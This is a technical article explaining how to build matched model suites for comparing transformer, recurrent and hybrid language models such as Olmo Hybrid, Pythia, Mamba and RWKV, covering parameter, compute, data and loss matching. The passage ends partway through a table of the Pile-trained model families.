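# Matched model suites for comparing transformers with non-transformer language models

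## Why models must be matched before their architectures are compared

A matched model suite is a set of language models that differ in architecture but are as similar as practical in training data, size or amount of computation. Researchers use these suites to study how architecture affects a language model. Most language models are transformers, a 2017 design in which a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier words to later ones. Since 2023, several groups have released models that replace attention in most or all layers with a recurrent update, a rule for revising a fixed-size summary of the text as each new word arrives. Models that use only recurrent updates are called recurrent models, and those that also use attention are called hybrids.

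A transformer and a non-transformer from different developers nearly always differ in more than architecture, including their training text, the amount of it used, and many settings of the training run. If we download one model of each kind and run the same tests on both, any of these differences could affect the results.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, a report from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on the same benchmarks. Among the hybrids, RecurrentGemma averages 23.7 on programming tasks, Olmo Hybrid 32.4 and Nemotron-H 37.1. These three models have 9, 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) respectively, and were trained on 2, 6 and 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their order by score is also their order by amount of training text, so the differences in score may not come only from how the hybrids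 are built. Merrill and colleagues warn that the differing datasets and token budgets make direct comparisons "less meaningful for evaluating architecture choices".

| Model | Kind | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (10²³ operations) | Math average | Code average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma | hybrid | 9B | 2T | 1.0 | 32.1 | 23.7 |
| Falcon Mamba | recurrent | 7B | 6T | 2.5 | 33.7 | 14.6 |
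| Olmo Hybrid | hybrid | 7B | 6T | 2.6 | 55.1 | 32.4 |
| Nemotron-H | hybrid | 8B | 15T | 7.2 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Olmo 3 | transformer | 7B | 6T | 2.6 | 54.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen 3 | transformer | 8B | 36T | 17.3 | 67.2 | 46.2 |

The last two rows show the gaps between models. Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 are both transformers of similar size, but they are 12.6 points apart in mathematics and 15.3 in code. Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 built as a close copy of Olmo 3 with most of the attention removed, differs from it by 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. On these averages, changing the architecture matters far less than whatever else differs between transformers from different makers.

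Matching token counts is not enough to isolate the effect of architecture either. Falcon Mamba and Olmo Hybrid are closely matched in size, tokens and compute, yet Falcon Mamba's code score is less than half of Olmo Hybrid's. Falcon Mamba was trained on a different dataset, however, and its individual scores look odd. It scores 37.5 on MBPP and 0.1 on HumanEval, which are both collections of short Python exercises, and a model that can do the first should not fail the second almost completely. A fault in the output format or evaluation software seems a more likely cause than the recurrent update. Merrill and colleagues had to run some of the recurrent baselines on older versions of a software library because the current version broke them.

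### Tokens, loss, checkpoints and seeds

A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training text is the corpus, and the number of tokens a model trains on is its token budget. During training, the model predicts each next token, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The recipe consists of the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule (how large the adjustments are at each stage), the batch size, the initial weights and the length of text the model processes at once.

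The usual measure of a language model is its loss, the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.6 gives a perplexity of about 13.5, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 or 14 equally likely tokens. Both numbers depend on the tokenizer, because longer tokens are harder to guess. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers can report bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes.

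The seed is a number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A team at Stanford trained five small GPT-2 models (124 million parameters each) on the OpenWebText corpus, each from a different seed. The team also released intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training that let researchers follow how a model learns. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses these models. The five models differ only by chance, so a difference between two architectures has to be larger than the differences among them before it can be attributed to architecture.

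This process produces a base model, which can only continue text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length or refuse requests. The scores in the table are for base models.

### How attention and recurrent models carry information

A transformer is a stack of layers. One part of each layer, the sequence mixer, moves information between token positions, and another part processes each position separately. The architectures compared here differ mainly in the sequence mixer.

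An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To produce the output at position t, it compares the query at t with the keys of all tokens up to t, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A token whose key closely matches the query dominates the average, however far back it is. The layer therefore has to keep every key and value, and each new token requires more comparisons than the last. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid*, a text twice as long takes four times the computation.

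A recurrent layer keeps a single matrix S, its state, and changes it at each token. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, give the rule in a simple form, which is that of the model Mamba-2 up to details:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The first term shrinks the old state by a factor αₜ between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the current token. The second term writes the new value vₜ into the state under the key kₜ. The query qₜ then reads the output oₜ from the state. As in attention, this output is a sum of past values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query, but the layer stores a single running sum instead of the separate keys and values.

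A small example shows how stored values can interfere. Suppose keys have two entries and nothing decays. The layer stores value v₁ under the key (1, 0) and v₂ under (0, 1), and reading with (1, 0) returns exactly v₁. If the layer then stores v₃ under (0.6, 0.8), reading with (1, 0) returns v₁ + 0.6 v₃ instead. A state can hold only as many non-interfering keys as each key has dimensions. Yang and colleagues call the interference beyond that number "memory collisions".

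The recurrent designs differ mainly in how they decide what to keep.

State-space models are recurrent models derived from control theory. Those before *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) applied the same update at every token. *Mamba* made the update depend on the input, so the layer can retain a name and discard a filler word. Mamba uses no attention, and its successor, Mamba-2, reduces the decay to the single number αₜ in the formula above.

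*RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) starts from a simplified attention in which the weight of a past token depends on its key and its distance. In version 4, which the paper describes, each channel reduces the weight of earlier tokens at its own learned rate, which is the same for every text. The same model weights can be used to train in parallel, like a transformer, and to generate text one step at a time from a fixed-size state.

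*Gated DeltaNet.* In Mamba-2 the decay weakens all stored associations equally, so the layer cannot drop one and spare the rest. Gated DeltaNet adds the delta rule, which first removes what the state holds under the current key and then writes the new value there:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and βₜ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the layer overwrites its memory. The layer clears its whole memory when αₜ is near 0 and edits a single entry when αₜ is near 1.

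*Hybrids* keep some attention, but the amount varies widely. Olmo Hybrid repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. In Nemotron-H, about 8% of the layers are attention, and Mamba-2 handles the rest of the sequence mixing. Falcon H1 runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side in every layer.

Recurrent layers need much less memory than attention layers at long contexts. At a context of 32,768 tokens, a full attention layer with the dimensions that Merrill and colleagues assume (32 heads of 128 numbers each, for keys and for values) stores about 268 million numbers, or 512 MiB at two bytes each. A Gated DeltaNet layer, the recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid, stores 30 matrices of 96 by 192, which is about 0.55 million numbers or 1.05 MiB. Doubling the context doubles the attention layer's memory but doesn't change the recurrent layer's. Full attention uses the most memory,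 and many transformers reduce it. Sharing keys and values among groups of heads reduces the layer to 128 MiB, and also restricting attention to the latest 4,096 tokens reduces it to 16 MiB, which is still about fifteen times as much as the recurrent layer.

### Recall against state tracking

A layer that stores everything and a layer that stores a summary should be good at different things, and theory says fairly precisely which.

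Attention has the advantage in recall, the exact retrieval of something earlier in the text. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, studied the simplest case, repeating a random string. If there are more possible strings than a model with a fixed-size state has states, some strings must leave it in the same state, and it cannot tell them apart. They prove that any such model gets the string wrong more than half the time once the string's information exceeds the state's capacity by more than one bit. A two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length grows exponentially with its number of attention heads. It finds the previous occurrence of the last few tokens and outputs the token that came next, which works as long as no such run of tokens occurs twice in the string.

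The proof alone would not matter much in practice because, as Jelassi and colleagues point out, a state of only 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens. So they also trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings, and the transformers needed a hundredth of the examples that the best recurrent model needed. When they trained on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested on longer ones, the recurrent models' accuracy fell to zero almost at once, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. They found the same gap in released models. Pythia, a family of transformers, beat Mamba models of similar size at looking up a number in a phone book placed in the prompt, even though the Mamba models predicted text better on average, as measured by perplexity on the Pile, the training corpus for both families.

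State tracking is the opposite case. The model has to apply a long series of changes in order and report the result, as in the shell game, where someone repeatedly swaps cups and the player must say where the ball is. Following a chess game from its moves and tracking the variables in a program are similar tasks. Merrill and colleagues summarise an argument from circuit complexity that transformers cannot do this in general. A transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of constant depth can solve. The shell game with five objects is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper as the input grows longer. If the two classes differ, no fixed-depth transformer can play this game correctly at every length. Complexity theorists widely believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads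 in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), which studies models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, derives limits on standard transformers that do not depend on this conjecture.

Not all recurrent models can track state. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that Mamba and its predecessor S4 also fall within TC⁰, so they have much the same limit as transformers, and its experiments confirm that both models do badly at such tasks. A recurrent model's ability to track state depends on the matrix that multiplies the old state. In Mamba, this matrix can only shrink or preserve each component of the state separately, but tracking swaps requires components to trade places.

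Gated DeltaNet can track state after a small change. For a state with two components, the key k = (1, −1)/√2 and the overwriting strength β at its maximum, the original rule multiplies the state by I − kkᵀ. This replaces both components with their average, which erases the difference between them. Olmo Hybrid doubles the subtracted term, and the resulting matrix, I − 2kkᵀ, has a negative eigenvalue and swaps the two components. RWKV-7, a later version of RWKV, can also track state. The Gated DeltaNet variants in Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 leave out the doubling, so two models that both use "Gated DeltaNet" may differ in their ability to track state.

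Merrill and colleagues tested the predictions by training three small models, a transformer, a recurrent model and a hybrid, on snippets of code. In the first task, the models had to give a variable's final value after up to 64 swaps. The transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of swaps increased, while the recurrent model and the hybrid stayed near perfect. In the second task, the models had to fetch one entry from a list of bits, and only the recurrent model's accuracy declined as the list grew. The third task combined the first two. The models had to follow a pointer through a series of swaps and then look up the list entry it pointed to, and only the hybrid remained accurate.

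These proofs concern what a network could represent, and the experiments use tasks chosen to bring out the difference. They don't establish how much ordinary text requires either ability. When Merrill and colleagues trained hybrids of about 1 billion parameters with and without the doubling, the two versions performed nearly the same on benchmark text, averaging 0.669 and 0.667 bits per byte.

Comparisons of unmatched models reveal little about how much a fixed-size state limits recall. On RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, Falcon Mamba falls from 68.2 at 4,000 tokens to 0.0 at 64,000, while Olmo Hybrid still scores 85.0 at 64,000. Theory predicts a decline of this kind for models with a fixed-size state. But the models in the comparison were not all prepared for long contexts in the same way, and Olmo Hybrid had a separate stage of training on long texts, so the scores do not establish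 how much of Falcon Mamba's drop comes from its fixed-size state.

### What this means for interpretability and alignment research

Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal activity, and alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended, developed most of their methods on transformers. But several developers have recently released hybrids. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert of Ai2 lists models from Qwen and Kimi with Gated DeltaNet layers and from IBM and Nvidia with Mamba layers. He guesses that there is about an even chance that one of the three leading closed models contains recurrent layers.

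*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was an early test of interpretability methods on Mamba and RWKV. One method was steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the model's internal activity to make some behaviour more or less likely. For certain behaviours, steering moved the recurrent models less than the transformers. How much we can conclude about architecture from this depends on how closely each pair was matched. The Mamba model and its transformer counterpart, BTLM, were both trained on the SlimPajama corpus, and Paulo and colleagues gave both the same chat training afterwards. The larger models they compared were RWKV version 5 and the chat version of Llama 2, which had been trained on different data and had its own post-training. A weaker response to steering in RWKV could therefore come from its recurrent state, the difference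 in training data or the difference in post-training.

Comparisons can mislead even when models share a training corpus. The logit lens, another method in the same study, passes a middle layer's activity through the model's output matrix to predict the next token. In the early layers, its predictions were much worse for Mamba than for RWKV. Paulo and colleagues say this is because Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and write them out, so its early layers decode to the token just read. This design choice is unrelated to recurrence, and builders of transformers can make it too.

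What researchers should do next depends on the cause. If a method for detecting deception fails on a hybrid because of the recurrent layers, researchers need a new method for a growing class of models. If it fails because of the data or the post-training, it would also fail on a transformer trained the same way, and a new method designed around the recurrent state would not help.

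## Choosing what to hold equal: data, tokens, parameters, compute or loss

Holding a quantity equal between two models rules it out as an explanation for a difference between them. Nobody can hold every quantity equal across two architectures at once, so the builder of a suite has to choose which ones to match, and that choice determines which questions researchers can answer with the suite.

### Matching the data

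Data-matched models train on the same corpus, with the same tokenizer and for the same number of tokens. In the strictest version, the training sequences and their order are also the same.

Training two models on the same corpus rules out the most obvious explanation for a gap between them, that one was trained on more code or more medical text, but it doesn't guarantee that they were trained on the same documents. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained each model on about 300 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens, as counted with Pythia's tokenizer, so some of the corpus was never used. They also trained a second set of models on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates, which has only 207 billion tokens, so those models went through it about one and a half times. A recurrent model "trained on the Pile" could match the training data of either set or neither.

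If two models share a tokenizer, their losses per token are comparable, and a billion tokens is the same amount of text for both. Their vocabularies are also the same size, which helps when matching parameter counts because every entry adds parameters. Olmo's vocabulary has 100,352 entries, about twice as many as Pythia's.

Once the token budgets are equal too, researchers can compare how much each architecture learns from a given amount of text, but the order of the text may still differ. Biderman and colleagues used the same order for every size of Pythia. They released the tokenised files and a script that reconstructs each batch, so anyone can train a recurrent model on the same batches. At any step, two models trained this way have been trained on the same text, so researchers can compare when each one learns a fact or memorises a passage.

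For questions about finished models, the order of the training data probably matters less. Biderman and colleagues tested whether a passage's position in that data affects how likely Pythia is to memorise it, and found that it does not. Even in the strictest data match, the initial weights differ because the two architectures have matrices of different shapes.

Context length, the number of tokens a model processes at once during training, is a training setting, but it also limits what the model can learn from the data. The Pythia models were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so training never required them to use anything further back. If a recurrent model trained on longer sequences is better at recall over 8,000 tokens, the reason may be those longer sequences rather than its architecture. Training both models with the same context length rules out this explanation, but it doesn't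 show how well each handles texts longer than any it trained on.

### Matching parameters

Parameter-matched models have the same number of parameters. If their training data also match, a researcher can ask which architecture performs better with that number of parameters. The models can still differ in how much computation they use and how they divide their parameters among their components.

Published model sizes can mislead because models differ in how many parameters they use for the vocabulary. A language model turns each token into a vector by looking it up in an embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. An output matrix of the same size then turns the last layer's vector into a score for every possible next token. Mamba uses one matrix for both jobs, while Pythia uses two because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier.

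Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which both trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, show how much this matters.

| | Pythia-160M | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| Width (numbers in each token's vector) | 768 | 768 |
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Rows in the embedding matrix | 50,304 | 50,280 |
| Parameters outside the embedding and output matrices | 85.1M | 90.5M |
| Embedding matrix | 38.6M | 38.6M |
| Output matrix | 38.6M | shared with the embedding |
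| Total | 162.3M | 129.1M |

The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* lists parameter counts for every size in the Pythia family. It gives Pythia-160M 162,322,944 parameters in total and 85,056,000 without embeddings. The difference is exactly two matrices of 50,304 by 768.

Mamba's parameter count can be calculated from the dimensions in the configuration file of Hugging Face's *ArthurZ/mamba-130m*, a converted copy of the model. Each layer has an input projection of 768 by 3,072 (2.36 million parameters), an output projection of 1,536 by 768 (1.18 million) and about 0.23 million parameters in smaller parts. The 24 layers total 90.5 million, and one matrix of 50,280 by 768 brings the count to 129.1 million. The original weights file, in State Space Models' *mamba-130m*, is 517 MB, which at four bytes per parameter also gives about 129 million. With two such matrices stored separately,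 the file would be about 671 MB.

Pythia is 26% larger than Mamba by total parameters, but 6% smaller when the embedding and output matrices are excluded. The difference in layers is also smaller than it looks, since two Mamba blocks are equivalent to one transformer layer, according to the Mamba documentation on GitHub.

Biderman and colleagues recommend non-embedding parameters as the measure of size for most analyses. The choice matters most for small models, because the embedding and unembedding matrices hold 73% of the parameters in Pythia-70M and 48% in Pythia-160M, but only 9% in Pythia-2.8B and 4% in Pythia-12B. Model names are also an unreliable guide to size, since Pythia-160M was called Pythia-125M until January 2023.

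"Non-embedding" parameter counts can also differ in whether they include the output matrix. For their small-scale experiments, Merrill and colleagues list 57 million non-embedding parameters for the smallest transformer and 73 million for the corresponding hybrid. They say in one place that such counts exclude both the input embedding matrix and the output matrix, but their formula subtracts only one, and the listed counts match the formula. The output matrix makes up 38.5 million of each count. Without it, the transformer has about 19 million parameters and the hybrid about 34 million, so the hybrid's layers are about 80% larger, compared with 28% by the listed counts.

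Those two models differ in size because Merrill and colleagues matched width, number of layers and number of heads (the units that work in parallel inside each sequence mixer) instead of parameter count. This is a natural way to test what happens when a developer swaps the sequence mixer and keeps the rest of the design. But the parameter counts can then differ, so a better score may simply reflect a larger model. Merrill and colleagues account for this by comparing performance at equal compute and using each model's exact size in their analysis.

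### Matching computation

Compute-matched models have used the same number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They let a researcher ask which architecture makes better use of a fixed budget, however the developer divides it between a larger model and more text. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, or four more.

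This estimate leaves out arithmetic that involves no parameters. The largest such computation in attention is comparing queries with keys and averaging the values. For a layer of width d and training sequences of length s, Merrill and colleagues count 4d² multiply-adds per token for the attention layer's weight matrices and about ds more for the comparing and averaging. The second term grows with sequence length. In Pythia-160M, it totals 18.9 million multiply-adds per token across all layers, or 22% of the non-embedding parameter count, compared with 3% in Pythia-12B. Training Pythia-160M on sequences of 32,768 tokens would have made this term 3.5 times the non-embedding parameter count.

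6ND also leaves out the arithmetic that recurrent layers do to update and read their state. The amount per token is the same at every sequence length. A Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid needs about 6.8 million multiply-adds per token for this, according to the formulas of Merrill and colleagues, which assume that the layer processes its training text in chunks of 256 tokens. Full attention of the same width needs fewer multiply-adds per token than this on sequences shorter than about 1,800 tokens, and more on longer ones.

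The estimate also depends on which parameters N includes. Looking up a row in the embedding matrix takes no arithmetic, but multiplying by the output matrix does. For Pythia-160M, 6ND gives 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP with the non-embedding parameter count and 2.9 × 10²⁰ with the total. Counting the layers, the output matrix and the attention term gives 2.6 × 10²⁰.

The same count for Mamba-130M gives 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, excluding the recurrent update. Mamba's state has about 590,000 numbers over all layers, so updating it should add no more than a few per cent. Pythia-160M therefore used up to a tenth more computation than Mamba-130M, although Mamba has more parameters outside the embeddings. A paper that calls this pair "matched" needs to specify which quantity is matched.

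The method behind a claimed compute match is worth checking, because it can vary within a paper. Merrill and colleagues use full compute counts for each architecture to fit their scaling laws, but use 6ND for one plot and for their table of the best model size at each budget.

### Matching training speed: how Ai2 sized Olmo Hybrid

Two models that need the same number of operations can take different amounts of time to train, because hardware runs some operations faster than others. A developer paying for GPU time may therefore prefer to match training throughput, the number of tokens a model processes per second. This comparison is practical but specific to one set of hardware and software, so the result may change when somebody writes faster code for the recurrent layer.

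Ai2 used throughput and parameters together to size Olmo Hybrid. Directly replacing attention with Gated DeltaNet makes a layer larger. Attention has four d × d weight matrices, where d is the model's width, for a total of 4d² parameters. In Gated DeltaNet, the queries and keys are three quarters as wide, but the values are one and a half times as wide and it adds a gate matrix, which brings the total to about 6d². At Olmo 3's width of 4,096, each replaced layer gains about 34 million parameters.

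Ai2 removed heads to make up for this and measured the speed of each version on 128 H100 GPUs.

| Model | Heads | Width | Parameters | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 32 | 4,096 | 6.8B | 8.0K |
| Olmo Hybrid, candidate | 32 | 4,096 | 7.7B | 7.7K |
| Olmo Hybrid, candidate | 31 | 3,968 | 7.4B | 7.7K |
| Olmo Hybrid, as trained | 30 | 3,840 | 7.0B | 8.2K |

With all 32 heads, the hybrid was 13% larger than Olmo 3 and 4% slower. Ai2 trained a version with 30 heads, which was 3% larger than Olmo 3 and slightly faster. Removing the first head did not change the speed, but removing the second raised it by 6%, so speed does not change smoothly with size. Merrill and colleagues describe the measurements as rough. Ai2 also moved the run to a newer GPU, the B200, about halfway through, and the speeds measured on H100s may not hold on it.

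To bring Olmo Hybrid this close to Olmo 3 in size and speed, Ai2 gave up keeping the rest of the design identical. Each head accounts for 128 numbers of the model's width, so removing heads narrowed the whole network, including the attention layers that the hybrid kept. A researcher comparing the models' internal vectors therefore has 4,096 numbers per token in Olmo 3 and 3,840 in Olmo Hybrid.

### Matching the loss

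Loss-matched models predict held-out text equally well at the checkpoints being compared. Researchers match loss to test whether equally good predictors still differ in other ways, such as recall or response to steering. Without this match, a weaker result for one architecture might only show that the model is worse in general. Matching loss usually requires letting the token budget, model size or compute differ.

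The relation between these quantities is a scaling law. Merrill and colleagues use the form that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss of a model with N parameters after D training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited data. The coefficients A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Merrill and colleagues use a β of 0.22 when they give all architectures the same exponents. At that value, doubling the data cuts the data term by about 14%.

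Researchers fit the five constants separately for each architecture, from many small models, and then compare them. For a model of size N, solving for D gives the number of tokens it needs to reach a target loss L:

D = (B / (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

A slightly lower B greatly reduces the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss. If one architecture's B is 10% lower and everything else is equal, it needs about 38% fewer tokens, because the number of tokens scales as B^(1/β) and 1/β is about 4.5. Merrill and colleagues write that cutting a coefficient by a factor of k saves a factor of k in resources, but by their formula this is true only if the exponent is 1.

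Two models with equal loss on one text can perform differently elsewhere. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on Common Crawl, a web corpus, with 35% fewer tokens, and matched its accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 49% fewer. When the losses matched, the hybrid must therefore already have been ahead on MMLU. It was probably still behind on some of six other benchmarks, where the savings ranged from 19% to 58%. A study that matches loss should name the text it used, and averaging the loss over several kinds of text is safer than using one kind. Merrill and colleagues average over 11 in their scaling experiments.

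The learning rate complicates the choice of checkpoints. Loss usually drops as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run, so a checkpoint from the middle looks worse than a model whose training was planned to end there. If one model's final checkpoint has the same loss as another's middle checkpoint, the match partly reflects their learning rate schedules. In the scaling experiments, Merrill and colleagues avoid this by lowering the learning rate to zero at each token budget before measuring the loss.

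### Why these matches exclude one another

Once the data and training recipe are fixed, the builder of a suite mainly chooses each model's size and token budget. For a given size and budget, the architecture determines the run's compute, its speed and, apart from chance, its loss. With only two settings to adjust, the builder cannot match all of these quantities across architectures.

Suppose both models have N parameters and train on D tokens. Their compute will differ if one architecture does more arithmetic per parameter, and their loss will differ if one learns better from the same text, which is usually what the researcher wants to measure. If the researcher instead equalises the loss by stopping the better model early, that model will have trained on less text. If the models have equal size and equal compute but need different amounts of compute per token, they must train on different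 numbers of tokens. Changing a model's shape can make one more quantity equal, as it did for Olmo Hybrid, but then the shapes differ.

A comparison at equal compute can let both model size and data differ, since each architecture may have its own best split of the budget between them. With C = 6ND fixed, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so that a one per cent larger model and one per cent more data would reduce the loss equally. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the fits of Merrill and colleagues give a best transformer of 4.7 billion parameters trained on 35.5 billion tokens and a best hybrid of 7.0 billion trained on 24.0 billion. These sizes are extrapolated from models of about 1 billion parameters or less. If they are right, at least one of the two architectures would be away from its best setting in a comparison at equal size and equal tokens.

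### One shared recipe or two separate ones

Choosing a training recipe is harder, because researchers have good reasons both to train the two architectures with the same settings and to train each with the settings that suit it best.

Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of the best possible performance. They trained every size of Pythia with batches of about 2 million tokens, four to eight times the usual size for models under 1 billion parameters. They also used a layer layout that developers generally avoid below 6 billion parameters. Even so, the models perform about as well as OPT, another transformer family, at equal size. In an early release of Pythia, EleutherAI had accidentally trained three sizes with double the batch size, and the two largest with a learning rate that fell to zero instead of to a tenth of its maximum. It retrained the suite to remove these inconsistencies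 and found no difference in benchmark performance, which is more evidence that such details matter little. But all of this evidence comes from transformers, and settings that work across sizes of one architecture may still not suit another.

When two architectures are trained with the same recipe, no difference in settings can explain the result. But the settings usually come from earlier work on one of the architectures, and may suit the other less well. Olmo Hybrid, for example, took most of its training configuration from Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues found that sudden spikes in the size of the gradient, which the optimiser uses to update the model's weights, became more frequent as Olmo 3 trained but stayed rare in Olmo Hybrid. They take this as preliminary evidence that the hybrid tolerates larger learning rates. If so, the shared learning rate may have been lower than ideal for it.

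When both models are trained with a recipe tuned for transformers, a recurrent model's win is more convincing because the recipe favored the transformer. If the recurrent model does worse, the result is much harder to interpret, since the recipe may be the cause. This may be why the pure Mamba-2 models fall behind at the largest size in the small-scale experiments.

Tuning each architecture separately avoids this problem and is the better way to find out what an architecture can do. For their tests on snippets of code, Merrill and colleagues tried a range of settings and reported the run with the highest accuracy at the hardest level for each architecture and task. A single bad learning rate could otherwise have made a model look incapable of a task it can learn. But the best runs can differ in learning rate, batch size or seed as well as in architecture. Picking the best run also favours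 an architecture with more attempts or more variable results. If a run succeeds by luck one time in five, ten attempts produce at least one success 89% of the time, and three attempts only 49%. Separate tuning is fair only if each architecture gets a similar number of runs and a similar range of settings.

A study can sometimes report both comparisons, as Ai2 did for long texts. Attention layers in both Olmo models encode position by rotating the query and key vectors. Olmo 3 used YaRN, which rescales the rotations to work on longer texts. Ai2 prepared one version of Olmo Hybrid with YaRN and another with DroPE, which removes the rotations. Merrill and colleagues expected DroPE to suit hybrids because the recurrent layers already carry information about word order.

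On the retrieval test RULER at 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3 with YaRN scores 70.9, the hybrid with YaRN 76.9 and the hybrid with DroPE 85.0. Merrill and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's 14.1-point advantage with DroPE, but the advantage is 6.0 points when both models use YaRN. The other 8.1 points come from switching the hybrid to DroPE. Without a score for Olmo 3 with DroPE, we can't say how much of that gain a transformer would also get.

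### From research question to matching rule

| Research question | Hold equal | Leave free, and report |
|---|---|---|
| Which architecture learns more from the same text? | Corpus, tokenizer, token budget, context length, non-embedding parameters | FLOP, training speed |
| What changes if only the sequence mixer changes? | Data, recipe, width, number of layers and heads | Parameters, FLOP |
| Which architecture gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation? | FLOP, counted separately for each architecture; corpus and tokenizer | Size and token budget, each at its best setting |
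| Which is cheaper to train on the hardware at hand? | Hardware, GPU time, corpus | FLOP, parameters; name the software version |
| When does each model learn a fact or memorise a passage? | The same sequences in the same order, with checkpoints at the same steps | Loss at each step |
| Do equally good predictors differ in recall, state tracking or internal structure? | Loss on a named set of texts; corpus and tokenizer | Tokens and FLOP needed to reach that loss |
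| Does an interpretability method work less well on recurrent models? | Data and approximate size, then a second comparison at equal loss | Width, number of layers, whether the embedding and output matrices are shared |
| Can an architecture learn a given task at all? | Data, approximate size, number of tuning runs and range of settings | The best settings for each architecture, with the results of all runs |

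## The families trained on the Pile: Pythia, Mamba and RWKV

Pythia, Mamba and RWKV are families of open language models trained on the Pile, an English-language text collection. Pythia models are transformers, while Mamba and RWKV models are recurrent. The first models in all three families came out in 2023, and their makers added more in 2024. Researchers can use these models to compare architectures across a range of sizes without training their own. But different teams trained them for different purposes, and they match less closely than one might expect from the shared corpus.

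### How Pythia became the common baseline

EleutherAI, an open research group, compiled the Pile in 2020 from many smaller datasets. Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia on it because it was free to download, models trained on it had scored better than models trained on popular web crawls, and other developers already used it widely. They considered a multilingual corpus but were not sure what the existing ones contained, and no multilingual corpus or set of tests was as well established. Pythia's tokenizer came from GPT-NeoX-20B, an earlier EleutherAI model, and had a vocabulary built from the Pile.

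Pythia's purpose was to show how transformers change during training and with model size. Each model has 154 checkpoints. One is the untrained network, ten come from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 were taken at intervals of 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens.

The checkpoints and the known data order let researchers change the data partway through training and retrain from there, or find when a behaviour appears. Biderman and colleagues did both. They made most pronouns feminine in the data for the last 7% or 21% of training, which reduced gender bias on the benchmark they targeted. They also tested whether a model does better on questions about terms that were common in its training data. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, this relationship appeared only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Smaller models hardly showed it.

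RWKV-4, described by Peng and colleagues in 2023, was also trained on the Pile. Two of the paper's co-authors, Stella Biderman and Quentin Anthony, had worked on Pythia, which the paper uses as one of its baselines. Gu and Dao then trained Mamba on the Pile with the same tokenizer and named Pythia and RWKV as their most important comparisons. Mamba-2, introduced in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), used the same corpus, tokenizer and token budget.

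Both recurrent projects soon moved to other data. In December 2023, Together AI's *mamba 3b slimpj* announced a Mamba model trained on 600 billion tokens of SlimPajama, using the same settings as the largest Pile model except for a longer learning-rate decay. *Eagle and Finch* (Peng, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) introduced RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 with a new tokenizer and a new multilingual corpus of 1.12 trillion tokens. These models therefore differ from RWKV-4 in data as well as architecture. To separate the two effects, the team also trained one 170-million-parameter RWKV-6 model on the Pile with the old tokenizer.

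### Sizes and releases

All the models below use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer.

| Family | Kind | Sizes trained on the Pile | Tokens | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | transformer | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 300B | 2,048 |
| RWKV-4 (2023) | recurrent | 169M, 430M, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B | 330B | 1,024 |
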